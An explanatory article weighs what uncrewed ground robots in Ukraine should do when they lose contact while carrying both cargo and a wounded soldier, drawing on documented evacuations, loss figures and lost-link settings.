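# Mission orders or the casualty on board: priorities for military ground robots that lose contact

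## What is the conflict between mission and casualty?

An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), or ground robot, has no driver on board. A remote operator or its own software steers it. Armies use UGVs mainly to carry ammunition, water and batteries toward the front and wounded soldiers back, often on the same trip. This works while an operator can watch through the cameras and change the plan. If the link fails partway, the vehicle may have both an unfinished delivery and a badly hurt person on board, and nobody can redirect it.

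### The running case

In a fictional but plausible case, a UGV leaves at night with ammunition for two positions. At the first, soldiers unload part of the cargo, control an unconscious comrade's bleeding and strap the casualty onto the vehicle. The UGV still has an order to reach the second position before dawn, but its link fails halfway there. The remaining ammunition is on board beside the casualty, and a surgical team is working some way behind the front.

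Five courses are open:

- (A) Take the covered route to the surgical team, which is slower but harder for drones to watch.
- (B) Take the fast open road to the surgical team.
- (C) Wait under cover for the link to come back.
- (D) Return to the casualty's unit, where soldiers can give first aid but not surgery.
- (E) Finish the delivery, then evacuate the casualty.

Asking whether the robot would choose the mission or the casualty is a little misleading, because ground robots are mostly still remotely operated, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the US research organisation. Under remote control, a person watches the video and sends steering commands the whole way, while autonomy hands some or all of that work to software. The commentary adds that what autonomy the robots have tends to cover narrow tasks, such as highlighting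 enemy positions, and not the driving.

So the "choice" is usually a setting that people chose beforehand. Engineers use the term lost-link behaviour for what a vehicle does by itself after losing contact, such as stopping, retracing its path or continuing. A vehicle that halts does something close to (C), without the cover, whether or not anyone considered a casualty when choosing the setting. Options (A), (B) and (E) need a vehicle that can follow a route unaided. The running case assumes one, but many vehicles now in service can't do this. Either way, the moral question is one for the people who chose the setting, and they may have answered it months earlier without realising it.

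### Why one vehicle does both jobs

Cheap surveillance drones fly over the roads near the front around the clock, and pilots use onboard cameras to steer first-person-view drones into the targets they find. According to RAND, Russian forces can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front line. NATO's *A Meeting of Medical Minds* (2026), the summary of a conference at which Ukrainian medical commanders briefed their allies, describes a "kill zone" of more than 30 kilometres astride the line. Medics inside it count as high-value targets. A Ukrainian colonel quoted in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine and NATO are developing an improved algorithm for the safe evacuation* accuses Russian forces of deliberately attacking evacuation teams and the wounded.

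A crewed rescue can therefore kill or injure more people than it saves. *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline*, a dispatch from the Kharkiv front for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reports that a drone hit an M113 armoured vehicle on its way to a casualty and killed the driver. Six more soldiers were injured in further attempts to reach the same person.

*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how supplies reach the front. Trucks take them to a distribution point in the rear, pickups and then motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles carry them forward, and soldiers take them the rest of the way on foot. Each transfer reduces the load and creates a pattern that Russian reconnaissance can detect. Evacuation follows the same route in reverse, with a casualty who may be unable to walk.

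Ground robots travel between the last place a crewed vehicle can reasonably go and the positions beyond it. They are small and electric, so they give off little heat, and a typical one costs about $10,000, according to CEPA. In one Ukrainian brigade, roughly 19 of every 20 ground-robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and the country's robots ran more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

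Using a supply vehicle to carry the wounded also has precedent. The *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025), for US Army special operations medics, describes casualty evacuation as a job for the non-medical vehicles a unit already uses for transport or resupply. Nichols (2024), in *Autonomous Platforms for Casualty Evacuation*, a survey for the US Department of Defense, found developers moving toward multipurpose vehicles, especially where logistics overlaps with moving casualties. Mukhina (2026), in *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people*, reports that a Ukrainian brigade took a robot off ammunition runs to fetch civilians wounded in a drone strike.

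Delivering cargo and evacuating casualties usually fit together well, because the vehicle carries cargo out and brings a casualty back in the same space. In the running example, the two jobs conflict only because the vehicle still has a second delivery to make.

A deeper problem comes from the main argument for using robots at all. Bidochko points out that mines, drones and bad terrain often destroy these machines, but that losing one does not add another casualty. This is true when the robot carries ammunition, but not when it carries a wounded person. Pressing on, accepting the risk and writing off a robot that gets stuck are habits formed on cargo runs, where they make sense because the machine is expendable. A setting that reflects those habits will still apply when the robot carries a casualty unless someone changes it.

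### Evacuation, orders and triage

Carrying a wounded soldier on a supply robot is casualty evacuation rather than medical evacuation. Medical evacuation uses dedicated medical transport with care on the way, while casualty evacuation uses whatever vehicle is available, with no assurance of medical staff or treatment during the trip. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Medical Support* (2026) makes much the same distinction and adds that casualty evacuation is neither a medical capability nor a medical responsibility. In a note to NATO's separate doctrine on medical evacuation, the United States calls it a command responsibility. On that view, the same officer in the running case is responsible for both the casualty's journey and the ammunition.

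Nichols thinks autonomy is already blurring this distinction, since a vehicle that monitors a critically injured passenger does more than transport them but much less than a medic would. The vehicle in the running case has no monitoring equipment, so nothing on board will detect it if the casualty's airway closes or the bleeding restarts.

NATO also says a patient should be put on a non-medical vehicle only if it will get them to the right facility safely and sooner than waiting for medical transport would. The soldiers at the first position may well have met that condition when they loaded their comrade, but it may no longer hold after the link fails.

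NATO aims for bleeding control within 10 minutes of injury, emergency care within one hour and surgery within two. Hungary has stated on record that it considers these timelines unachievable in a large, high-intensity war against an advanced enemy, and Ukrainian experience supports this. The April conference summary describes the "Golden Hour", the old standard of advanced care within 60 minutes, as impossible in the kill zone, where medics may have to look after a casualty for days. In the brigade that CEPA visited, the average wait for evacuation was a week. Time still matters to a particular unconscious soldier, but a rule based on the two-hour target would be broken before the vehicle arrived.

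When the timelines are not met, NATO requires the medical adviser to explain the risk and the commander to weigh it against operational necessity. The requirement does not specify how much risk a given operational need justifies. It also assumes that the commander is informed and able to act, which is no longer the case once the robot loses contact.

The commander leaves behind a mission order, which sets out the unit's task, time limits and constraints. A good order also states the commander's intent, a few lines on the purpose and desired end state that subordinates can use when the order no longer fits the situation. Suppose the intent in the running case is that the second position can hold through the following day. Delivery before dawn serves that purpose, but so might a mid-morning delivery by heavy aerial drone, which is how some Ukrainian positions already get nearly all their supplies.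 A human driver who knew the intent could work this out and turn toward the surgeons with a fairly clear conscience. Software can act on the intent only to the extent that someone has translated it into conditions the vehicle can check.

Rules of engagement and triage also come up often in this debate, but both cover less of the running case than people tend to expect. Rules of engagement are a state's directives to its forces on when, where and how they may use force, and an unarmed carrier looking for a route to a surgeon is not using force. Triage is the sorting of the wounded by the urgency of their need and the good that treatment can do. It ranks patients only against each other, so it does not by itself determine whether a patient takes priority over a crate of ammunition.

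### Four conflicts in one trip

People who argue about a case like this one are often arguing about different things. The case involves at least four conflicts, and a priority rule (a written rule for which aim gives way when two cannot both be met) can resolve one of them without resolving the others.

The obvious conflict is between the mission and the casualty, or between (E) and every option that puts the casualty first. The ammunition is for soldiers, some of whom may die without it, though the word "mission" makes this side sound abstract. Their need is hard to judge from the vehicle. One life is certainly on board and in danger, while the second position may be down to its last magazines or may have enough ammunition for two days. If it has enough, there is hardly a conflict. Much of the disagreement here is likely to be about facts, even where it appears to be about values.

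Without the second position, the vehicle would have no delivery left to make and everyone would agree that the casualty comes first, but (A), (B) and (C) would all still be options. The choice would be between speed and concealment for the same casualty. The casualty's chance of arriving alive is roughly the chance that nothing hits the vehicle multiplied by the chance that the casualty lives long enough to complete the journey. The covered route is supposed to raise the first chance and lower the second, but it may not raise the first, since a few minutes in full view could be less dangerous than hours half-hidden. The casualty's bleeding is controlled, which allows some time, but unconsciousness suggests that something else may be badly wrong. "Casualty first" doesn't settle the choice, and a designer who takes it to mean "fastest route to surgery" could get the casualty killed on the open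 road.

The third conflict is between the casualty on board and others waiting for the same robot, and it cannot be detected from inside the vehicle. If the robot takes the open road and a drone destroys it, or if it sits under cover until the following night, the next wounded soldier waits longer. The team in CEPA's dispatch had several such demands on its robots. One evening it judged an evacuation too risky, used the night for a supply run and the recovery of a stranded robot, and brought out the wounded man and one other the night after. NATO allows for temporary rules when demand exceeds capacity, with the aim of saving the greatest number. This concern should carry less weight for ground robots, which are far easier to replace than helicopters. Ukrainian units have been willing to use up several on one person, as the title *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) indicates.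 The concern matters mainly where a sector has one working vehicle and several people waiting for it.

Unlike the others, the last conflict, between the old order and new facts, need not involve any clash of values. The commander set the dawn deadline before there was a casualty. Someone presumably approved loading the casualty while the link was still up, and either meant the deadline to stand or did not think about it. Since then the second position may have withdrawn, received its ammunition by air, or come under attack and need it more urgently. A commander who knew all this might settle the matter with a short order. Option (C) depends on that order arriving in time, and the wait uses up hours of darkness. Option (D) provides neither surgery nor a delivery, so it looks like the weakest of the five, but it does return the casualty to people who can examine them and who may have a working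 radio.

A rule of "follow the last order received" would send the vehicle on to the second position simply because that order was the most recent one in its memory. It would look as though someone had decided that the ammunition mattered more than the casualty, though possibly nobody had.

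## What has happened when robots carried the wounded in Ukraine?

Ukraine's ground robots ran about 25,000 missions in August 2026, more than three times January's 7,511. November was the busiest month so far, with 31,769 missions, and brought the total for the eleven months to 203,019, according to the defence ministry's latest count in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. Growth may be levelling off, since October had already reached 31,398, according to Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. The fleet had expanded the year before, when manufacturers delivered about 15,000 vehicles to front-line units, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy.

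These totals are a poor guide to evacuation because the ministry counts supply and evacuation together, and Farrell notes that the vast majority of missions are simple logistics runs. Colonel Ihor Plis of Ukraine's Medical Forces Command said in September 2026 that robots carry out 0.25 to 0.3 per cent of all evacuations, according to Главком's *Яку частку медичних евакуацій на фронті забезпечують роботи* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site Glavcom. Nearly everyone else still leaves on foot or by armoured vehicle, car, quad bike or motorcycle. By contrast, the Modern War Institute credits robots with 80 per cent of one brigade's logistics and 90 per cent in the contested cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. The National Guard's aerial drones and ground robots together moved nearly 6,200 tonnes of cargo and 499 service members, some of them dead, or about twelve tonnes of cargo for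 each person, according to Укрінформ's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів*, from the national news agency.

The few casualties who travel by robot are not typical either. Plis says a robot is sometimes the only chance of getting a person out, in places where a crew would almost certainly take losses. Robots are therefore sent for many of the casualties nothing else can reach, and a high failure rate on such trips would not by itself show that they are worse than the alternatives. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, announced in July 2026 that the army would scale up evacuation by robot, according to Костенко (2026), in *Сирський заявив про масштабування евакуації поранених за допомогою НРК*.

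### The MAUL rescue

The best-documented case is the MAUL, an evacuation robot that the 1st Separate Medical Battalion developed on a quad bike chassis. It has an internal combustion engine and a closed, armoured capsule for the casualty. On a single mission in November 2025, a mine blew off one of its wheels and a Russian drone attacked the capsule with a wounded soldier inside. The two events circulate as separate stories, but the news agency report, УНН's *Український робот-евакуатор MAUL після підриву на міні та удару дрона*, places them in the same trip. So does the battalion's own account of what it called Operation Gver, which appears in dev.ua's *MAUL IRC with armored capsule successfully evacuated wounded Ukrainian soldier*.

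The soldier had a shattered foot and had been waiting for 33 days. Aerial drones brought food and water, according to *Robot rescue* in Soldier, the British Army's magazine. The battalion had already failed six times to get the soldier out, and had lost robots trying. On the successful attempt, the MAUL hit an anti-personnel mine on the way to the soldier but still responded to its controls, and the operators carried on. The soldier climbed into the capsule. On the way back, a Russian drone dropped a munition, and the capsule kept the fragments out. The mission took 5 hours and 58 minutes. Medics stabilised the soldier at the hand-over, and surgeons later amputated the limb.

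The Modern War Institute reports that the robot fetched the soldier from 64 kilometres inside Russian-held territory, while Soldier gives about 30. According to the battalion's figures, 64 kilometres was the length of the whole route, which explains most of the difference. If the robot returned by a similar route, the soldier was about 32 kilometres from the starting point and somewhat less than that behind the Russian line.

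The robot drove 37 of the 64 kilometres on the damaged wheel, so it must have hit the mine about 27 kilometres in, perhaps five short of the pick-up. Soldier puts the explosion halfway to the pick-up, which is hard to reconcile with these distances, but in both versions the capsule was empty at the time.

Turning back would have risked only a machine, but someone who had already waited a month would have had to wait longer. Carrying on meant putting a person into a damaged vehicle for about 32 kilometres, with a real chance that it would break down where nobody could come to help. After six failures, the operators probably saw little promise in waiting for a better attempt. The rescue worked, but they had no way of knowing that it would, and if the wheel assembly had given out ten kilometres into the return, the same decision would now look reckless. A standing instruction to bring damaged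 vehicles home makes good sense for a supply robot, but here it would have ended the rescue just short of the casualty.

The mission was also much slower than the speeds reported by the battalion's soldiers and the developer. The battalion chose a combustion engine because a slow target is easier for drone pilots to hit, and its soldiers speak of 70 kilometres an hour. In December 2026 the developer reported 90 on the way to a casualty and 78 with the casualty aboard, according to *Броньована капсула та швидкість 90 км/год*, on the site of the Ukrainian television channel 24 Канал. Operation Gver averaged 13 and peaked at 29. At 13, the route should have taken under five hours, so the robot presumably spent about an hour standing still. A 20-kilometre trip to a surgical team would take about an hour and a half at 13 kilometres an hour and about a quarter of an hour at 78. Comparing the covered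 route with the open road in the running case therefore requires knowing which speed applies that night.

Other MAULs have survived heavier fire. A squad leader in ArmyInform's *They set it on fire, but it kept going* (2025) describes one that kept driving while burning, after two hits from first-person-view drones and two dropped munitions. Another time, a MAUL withstood about 30 close shell bursts. It is unclear from the article whether anyone was in the capsule either time. If someone was inside the burning one, it is hard to say what its operators should have done, since stopping may be as dangerous as continuing.

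### Several robots for one casualty

Murdoch reports from an interview with Maksym Shtrul, a company commander in the same battalion, that it used about four robots to bring out one soldier in one of its first big operations. Shtrul also described a robot that was attacked by artillery and about 15 first-person-view drones while crossing open ground. This may have been a different mission, and Murdoch does not give its outcome. Plis mentions a unit that lost five robots in a row on one mission.

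A unit that uses up four or five robots to evacuate one soldier is acting as though the casualty matters more than the robots. But Plis adds that Russian fire often hits the robots on their way to the position, before they have a casualty aboard. A commander who accepts heavy losses on the way in is risking equipment, so those losses don't show how much risk the same commander would accept on the way out with a casualty aboard.

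Many people make decisions during one of these trips, according to Shtrul. A specialist prepares the route, a medic keeps in contact with the casualty and helps get them ready for loading, operators watch the link, and engineers stand by for mechanical trouble. Plans can still fail because a glide bomb has left a crater five metres deep in the road or a fallen tree blocks the only way through. If the casualty needs immediate care, the robot may have to stop near another Ukrainian position.

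In the running case, the second position, where the ammunition is supposed to go, also has soldiers who could clear an airway or tighten a tourniquet. Finishing the delivery would therefore bring the casualty to some help, though not to surgery, so option (E) is a little less bad medically than it sounds. How much less depends on how far away the position is and whether it is under attack.

### Delivery first, then three casualties

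ArmyInform's *One for three* describes the mission closest to the running case, carried out by the 33rd Separate Mechanized Brigade. Operators used a TerMIT, a general-purpose Ukrainian ground robot, to deliver equipment to the edge of the combat area. On the same battery charge, the robot brought two wounded soldiers to the point where another vehicle took over. It then went back for a third, who was making his own way to the pick-up point. The operation lasted more than ten hours.

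The brigade seems never to have had to choose between cargo and casualty, because it emptied the vehicle before loading anyone. Plis describes the usual combined trip in the same sequence. The brigade's delivery still used some of the charge and time that the evacuation depended on. Taking the first two soldiers together and leaving the one who could walk until last also seems sensible, at least if the other two were in a worse state.

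No robot in the missions described here completed a delivery with a wounded soldier already on board. It may still happen, because a unit that did this would have little reason to publicise it, and could easily do it without much thought on a supply run with two stops. But option (E) would depart from the practice that Ukrainian units describe.

### Treating before moving

In autumn 2026, National Guard soldiers on the Dobropillia front, in the Donetsk region, had a wounded comrade who needed more than a litre of blood before a robot could carry him. An aerial drone delivered the blood. The soldiers then evacuated him with a monowheel and a ground robot, which covered 14 kilometres, according to *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (Vivdych, 2026). An adult has roughly five litres of blood, so this was a large transfusion to give at a front-line position.

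Whoever made that decision accepted a delay to improve the soldier's chances on the robot, where nobody could have given the blood. Focusing only on speed makes it easy to overlook this reason to wait. The decision also suggests a problem with relying on supply runs for evacuation. When a robot is already at the position and the next one may be days away, the soldiers there have a strong reason to load a casualty at once, whether or not the casualty is fit to travel. In the running case, they controlled the bleeding and loaded an unconscious comrade. That may have been right, but nothing in the case establishes that it was the best time to do so.

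Protection for the casualty also varies. The 13th Khartiia Brigade moved a soldier on a wheeled robot called the Tarhan, on a 24-kilometre trip that ended 12 kilometres behind the front. His comrades left his helmet and body armour on and spread an "armor blanket" over him, according to Militarnyi's *Khartiia ground drone evacuates wounded soldier 12 km from the front line*. Plis notes that on most robots the casualty lies in the open and sometimes has to shoot at drones. Mukhina reports that when the K-2 brigade sent its supply robot for wounded civilians, its soldiers walked the entire route to protect it. This gave up much of the advantage of having no crew.

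Many of these rescues depended on what the casualty could still do. The soldier in Operation Gver climbed into the capsule, and the third man in the TerMIT mission walked towards the robot. An unconscious person can't do these things or answer a medic's questions, so most of the encouraging cases involve people in better condition than the casualty in the running case.

### Stranded, transferred or worse

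The failures described in published accounts tend to be delays. Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine’s Frontline* (2025) mentions three wounded soldiers who spent more than a month near the front before robots rescued them. It also quotes Douglas Davis, an American radiologist who volunteers in Ukraine, as saying that many patients lost limbs mainly because a tourniquet had stayed on too long.

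A robot can add to that harm even on a trip that counts as a completed evacuation. Artem Yatsenko, who coordinates rotations for the volunteer medical battalion Hospitallers, gives the example of a soldier who spends hours on a robot with a tourniquet high on the groin. Главком quotes him as saying that the soldier may lose the whole leg, whereas medics in an armoured vehicle could loosen or move the tourniquet and save the leg.

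In *Військові відчувають гострий дефіцит броньованих машин для медичної евакуації* (Бережна, 2026), an article on the news site Focus, commanders of the 1st Separate Medical Battalion describe their plan for a casualty who gets worse on the way. If the soldier loses consciousness in the robot's capsule, an armoured vehicle should drive forward to meet the robot. Such vehicles carry ventilators and patient monitors, and medics have had to start blood transfusions and resuscitation in them on the move. The plan accepts more risk to a crew because the casualty's condition has changed, so it is a priority rule, even if it sounds like ordinary medical sense. It also depends on contact with the robot. In the running case, the casualty is unconscious from the start, so there is already a reason to send a vehicle, but its crew would have to guess where the robot was.

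Units worry about the robot stopping in the open with someone aboard. According to Small Wars Journal, soldiers cannot take the risk that a lost signal or technical failure will leave the casualty exposed to drones. None of the accounts above names a soldier who died on a robot, but these vehicles attract so much fire that some soldiers probably have.

### What the loss figures measure

The commander of a ground-robot company in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal in the summer of 2025 that the company had lost two vehicles in its last 60 missions, a loss rate of 3.3 per cent. One was lost through operator error and the other to a first-person-view drone.

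The 1st Separate Medical Battalion's figures look far worse. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that 51.9 per cent of the MAUL's evacuation missions ended with the casualty reaching the next stage of medical care, and that the average MAUL brought out 1.92 wounded soldiers during its life (*У Першому медбаті розкрили статистику евакуацій НРК Мауль*, 2026). These two numbers give a rough loss rate. If each successful mission carried one casualty, the average vehicle made 1.92 ÷ 0.519, or about 3.7, evacuation attempts. If most vehicles ended their lives on such an attempt, the battalion lost one on roughly 27 per cent of attempts. This estimate does not account for supply runs or vehicles that wore out, so the true figure could be a good deal lower.

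These figures do not establish that the MAUL is eight times more dangerous than the 92nd Brigade's robots. The 92nd's figure does not separate evacuations from other work, is more than a year older, and comes from a different sector. The sample of sixty missions is also small, and its two losses give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 11.5 per cent for the underlying loss rate. The battalion's robots collect people whom other vehicles can't reach, which may account for much of the difference.

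A larger problem is that neither figure measures how many casualties survive. Suppose ten casualties are in cut-off positions. The unit judges four of the trips too dangerous to start, and two of those four soldiers die waiting. Robots set out for the other six. A drone destroys one robot on the way in, and the remaining five each load a casualty. One casualty dies on the way back, and four reach the medics. The unit can truthfully report that it lost one robot in six missions, or that two-thirds of its missions succeeded. Of the five casualties carried, 80 per cent survived. Of the original ten, four are with medics, three are dead and three are still waiting.

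The relevant number in the running case is the 80 per cent chance that a casualty already on board arrives alive, and none of the published figures measures it. The MAUL's 51.9 per cent comes closest, but a mission can fail before anyone is aboard. Operation Gver succeeded in only one of seven attempts, about 14 per cent, yet its only casualty lived. A vehicle can also return with a passenger who has died, and that trip would look like a success in a count of lost vehicles.

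Missions that never start also distort the statistics. The team in CEPA's dispatch put off a risky evacuation by a night, which was probably the right decision but also kept a likely failure out of the count. The more careful a unit is about when it sends a robot, the better its record will look, because that record leaves out the casualties who deteriorate while they wait.

Publicity also skews the record towards successes. Accounts of individual missions come largely from the units that carried them out, through press services, social media posts and interviews. A brigade has good reason to release footage of a comrade coming home and to withhold footage of a death, partly out of concern for the family. The official system rewards only successful missions. According to Farrell, units log each one in the army's Delta software and earn points that they can spend on equipment. UNITED24 Media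 says that every mission is logged in Delta and that specialists from the defence innovation cluster Brave1 verify the results. Delta may well include the failures, then, but the published totals count only completed missions.

Even counts of damaged robots can be unreliable. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*), while the General Staff's separate tally since 2022 stood at 3,213 on 23 November. The two counts may define a hit differently, but a figure for less than one year should not exceed the figure for nearly five. Deaths on the way to surgery are harder to count than wrecked robots.

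### A separate vehicle or the supply fleet?

People who use these robots disagree about whether they should carry the wounded. Ihor Lutsenko, a soldier and co-founder of a support centre for aerial reconnaissance, argues that today's robots are usually fit only for recovering the dead. In his view, units put living soldiers on them out of despair because they have nothing better, Бережна reports. The head of Khartiia's robot department, who goes by the call sign Mathematician, also calls robot evacuation a last resort but accepts that it is sometimes necessary. He wants "a separate vehicle, not a regular logistics vehicle", with higher technical requirements and serious preparation. His brigade commander, Colonel Maksym Holubok, is more optimistic, and told Militarnyi that robots should eventually replace people completely in logistics and evacuation.

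The 1st Separate Medical Battalion acted on the case for a separate vehicle. Its soldiers say in Межа's *The military showed off a MAUL evacuation robot with a diesel engine* that the models on the market had technical limitations or were not meant for the wounded. In dev.ua's *This is the last chance for the wounded to stay alive*, a soldier with the call sign Banker says the battalion tried almost everything available and kept finding the same faults: a top speed of 9 to 12 kilometres an hour, and batteries that ran flat after 20 minutes. He adds that preparation takes longer than the drive, and that an electric robot uses up its charge while it stands ready. The TerMIT lasted ten hours on one charge, which suggests that not every electric robot has this problem, though it may have spent much of that time waiting.

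But at Pokrovsk the battalion also used the MAUL, an evacuation vehicle, for supply runs, because there were no casualties at the time and provisions were needed more. One MAUL hit a mine on such a run and stayed where it was. Supporters of separate fleets could point out that an evacuation vehicle was lost while delivering supplies. Opponents could reply that soldiers who run out of food and water are in danger too, and that it would have been odd to leave a working robot parked.

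Money does not seem to be the main obstacle to a dedicated fleet. Soldier puts the price of a MAUL at around £15,000, about twice the $10,000 that CEPA gives for a typical ground robot. At 1.92 casualties per vehicle, the hardware costs less than £8,000 per person evacuated. Finding enough people may be harder. Six people take part in operating a MAUL, although three can manage, and a crewed evacuation vehicle needs four, according to ArmyInform. The robot keeps its operators out of danger, but with a team of six it takes more labour than a crewed vehicle.

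The better argument for using one robot for both supply and evacuation is that a supply robot may already be there. Plis notes that a casualty can wait several days for a combined trip, and a dedicated evacuation robot would have to make the dangerous approach just to collect the casualty. In the running case, the soldiers at the first position used the supply robot in front of them and were not choosing between it and an ambulance.

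Many medics want robots and armoured vehicles to work as one system, with the robot covering the most dangerous stretch and a medical crew taking over as soon as possible. But the crews have too few armoured vehicles. Bohdan Korylchuk, who heads the medical service of the National Guard's Khartiia corps, puts the shortage at 80 per cent. Бережна reports that during 2026 the state contracted for tens of thousands of ground robots and almost no new armoured vehicles. Some of the anger at robots in this debate is about that imbalance, which better robots would not fix.

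In the running case, a dedicated evacuation vehicle would remove the conflict between mission and casualty, and some of the legal complications of carrying ammunition and a wounded soldier together, but it would still have to choose a route. An army that can't afford two fleets might get part of the benefit by treating any supply robot as an evacuation vehicle once someone straps a casualty to it. For this to work after the link fails, the soldiers loading the robot would need a way to change its orders on the spot.

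## What does a ground robot do when it loses contact?

Changing a robot's orders when a casualty is loaded only helps if the vehicle can follow the new ones without an operator, and most ground robots in service can do very little alone. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* that a robot without its control channel either stops or enters an uncontrolled state. The risk to a casualty on board therefore depends heavily on how often the link fails, for how long and why.

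### How the links fail

A direct radio link works best with nothing solid between the operator's antenna and the robot's, but ground robots sit low and drive behind things. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine who wrote the Modern War Institute's article on Ukraine's robots, drove a bomb-disposal robot every day in Afghanistan in 2013. His team failed most often because it lost line of sight to the robot around buildings and ditches, and the team leader then had to disarm the bomb by hand. In Ukraine, Russian jammers also flood the robots' frequencies with noise, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes do the same to Ukrainian robots.

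A hill between robot and operator matters much less with a satellite link, because the signal goes up instead of along the ground. Ukrainian units rely heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the US company SpaceX. A Starlink terminal needs a fairly clear view of the sky, and it uses GPS to find its position before it connects. Trees therefore weaken the link, and heavy jamming can cut it completely, according to CEPA.

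Starlink can also fail everywhere at once. In July 2025 an internal software failure caused an outage, and at 22:41 Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down "across the entire front". Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025) reports that crews flew combat missions without video during the outage. Service was back by 01:05, according to Forces News, a British military news outlet.

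In October 2026, SpaceX restricted Ukraine's military accounts without warning at the request of the White House, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Connections began to drop at speeds from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the unit and platform, and service had not fully recovered two days later. One corps quoted in The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) said aerial drones lost their connection for 10 to 20 seconds but kept flying. Most ground robots never reach such speeds, but the MAUL's developer says it can travel at 78 kilometres an hour with a casualty aboard. A MAUL on one of the affected accounts could therefore have lost its link by driving fast on an open road.

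In a mesh network, each radio passes on the others' signals, so a command can go around an obstacle through any radios in reach. CEPA gives a typical range of about 7 kilometres, or 30 if a small aircraft carries a transmitter. The 92nd Assault Brigade sometimes sends a separate robot forward as a relay. A mesh with many radios still works well after losing one, but near the front there may be only one relay in reach, and a drone that destroys it also cuts off the robot beyond it.

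Jamming does not affect a fibre-optic cable trailed behind the robot, but RAND points out that the cable limits the robot's range and that a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can sever it. Contact may return when a jammer switches off or a satellite service comes back, but a robot with a severed cable and no second link could wait all night without regaining contact.

### The 1.7-kilometre evacuation

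Eugene, a company commander in the 92nd Brigade, once worked as navigator for another unit that relied only on Starlink. He told CEPA that the unit's robot was carrying a casualty along an ordinary road, entirely inside the kill zone, and that the connection dropped every five metres. The robot took two and a half hours to cover 1.7 kilometres.

Taken literally, this means about 340 interruptions and an average of 26 seconds for every five metres. At the 13 kilometres an hour that the MAUL averaged on Operation Gver, the whole stretch would have taken about eight minutes, so the robot must have spent most of the journey standing still on the road.

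Eugene put its survival down to luck and said that 95 of 100 such missions would fail. This is one navigator's guess, based on a trip that succeeded, not a measured failure rate. An officer quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says robots fail to arrive four times out of five in some conditions, but blames drones and rough terrain. Neither figure measures the risk from a bad link alone.

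### How crews prepare for a lost link

Crews work hard to avoid losing contact. The 92nd Brigade's delivery robot has 16 connection points and switches automatically to whichever offers the best link. GPS often drops out, so its operators steer by landmarks in the video from a small aerial drone. Soldiers told the Kyiv Post that a drone always scouts the route ahead of an evacuation robot.

When operators in the 1st Separate Medical Battalion expect a communications problem, they can move the robot into cover first, according to Murdoch. This is probably the most useful of these drills for a casualty, because the robot is already hidden when it loses contact. But the drill requires some warning, and while a crew can see an upcoming tree line on the map, it can't foresee a software failure at Starlink.

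If a robot stops for good, the 92nd Brigade can send another to fetch it. The brigade's engineers welded a hook to a TerMIT, which they call Mr. Hook. On the night CEPA visited, it caught a stranded robot after several attempts and brought it back, a load of nearly 270 kilograms including the robot's cargo. This works well for cargo, where a night's delay may matter little. With an unconscious casualty on board, the crew would have to get a second robot through the same fire and then tow the first over rough ground, because neither machine can move a person onto the other.

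Sometimes the link comes back. Bidochko describes a Bizon robot that went to fetch a casualty near Pokrovsk in March 2026, on a route of about 12 kilometres each way that took 12 hours. A first-person-view drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the casualty survived.

### Stopping and waiting

The simplest lost-link behaviour is to stop. This takes only a timer that cuts the motors when commands stop arriving, so the vehicle can do it without a map, a camera or knowledge of its position.

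Stopping is a sensible default for most machines, since a vehicle that nobody controls can run people over. *Safety for UGVs*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, describes an independent monitor that can stop or slow a ground robot when it breaks a safety rule. This works because the danger comes from the robot's own movement. But stopping on an open road doesn't protect a casualty on board from drones or from the effects of the wound.

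Some invented numbers illustrate the danger of stopping in the open. Suppose a robot in the open has a 20 per cent chance of being hit by a drone in any half-hour. If it stops there for a two-and-a-half-hour outage, its chance of surviving is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33 per cent. If it could drive to cover in ten minutes, its chance would be about 93 per cent, provided that it got there and the cover worked. Even if the unsteered drive had a 60 per cent chance of killing the casualty for other reasons, the casualty's overall chance of survival would be about 37 per cent, still slightly better than stopping.

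This assumes the same risk whether or not the robot is moving, which is probably wrong. Drone pilots look for movement, and a small electric robot sitting still at night is hard to see. If standing still reduced the risk to 5 per cent per half-hour, the robot would have a 77 per cent chance of surviving the outage, and the drive to cover would have to succeed about five times in six to match that. So stopping in the open isn't always the worst choice when considering enemy fire alone. But these figures leave out the casualty's wound, and someone with a blocked airway would not survive a long wait even if no drone came.

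Stopping is usually tolerable when the robot is carrying ammunition. The second position might run short, and a drone might destroy the load, but the ammunition won't deteriorate in a few hours, and Mr. Hook can try again the next day.

A more useful setting is to wait, try every available link, and do something else when a timer runs out. The vehicle needs enough battery for the wait and preferably more than one kind of link. Setting the timer is the difficult part, because it should outlast a temporary gap without delaying the response to a real loss for too long. Melon Robotics, an anonymous wiki on underwater robots, gives typical timeouts of 60 to 300 seconds for long-range vehicles. It is a weak source and doesn't cover ground robots, but the trade-off is the same on land.

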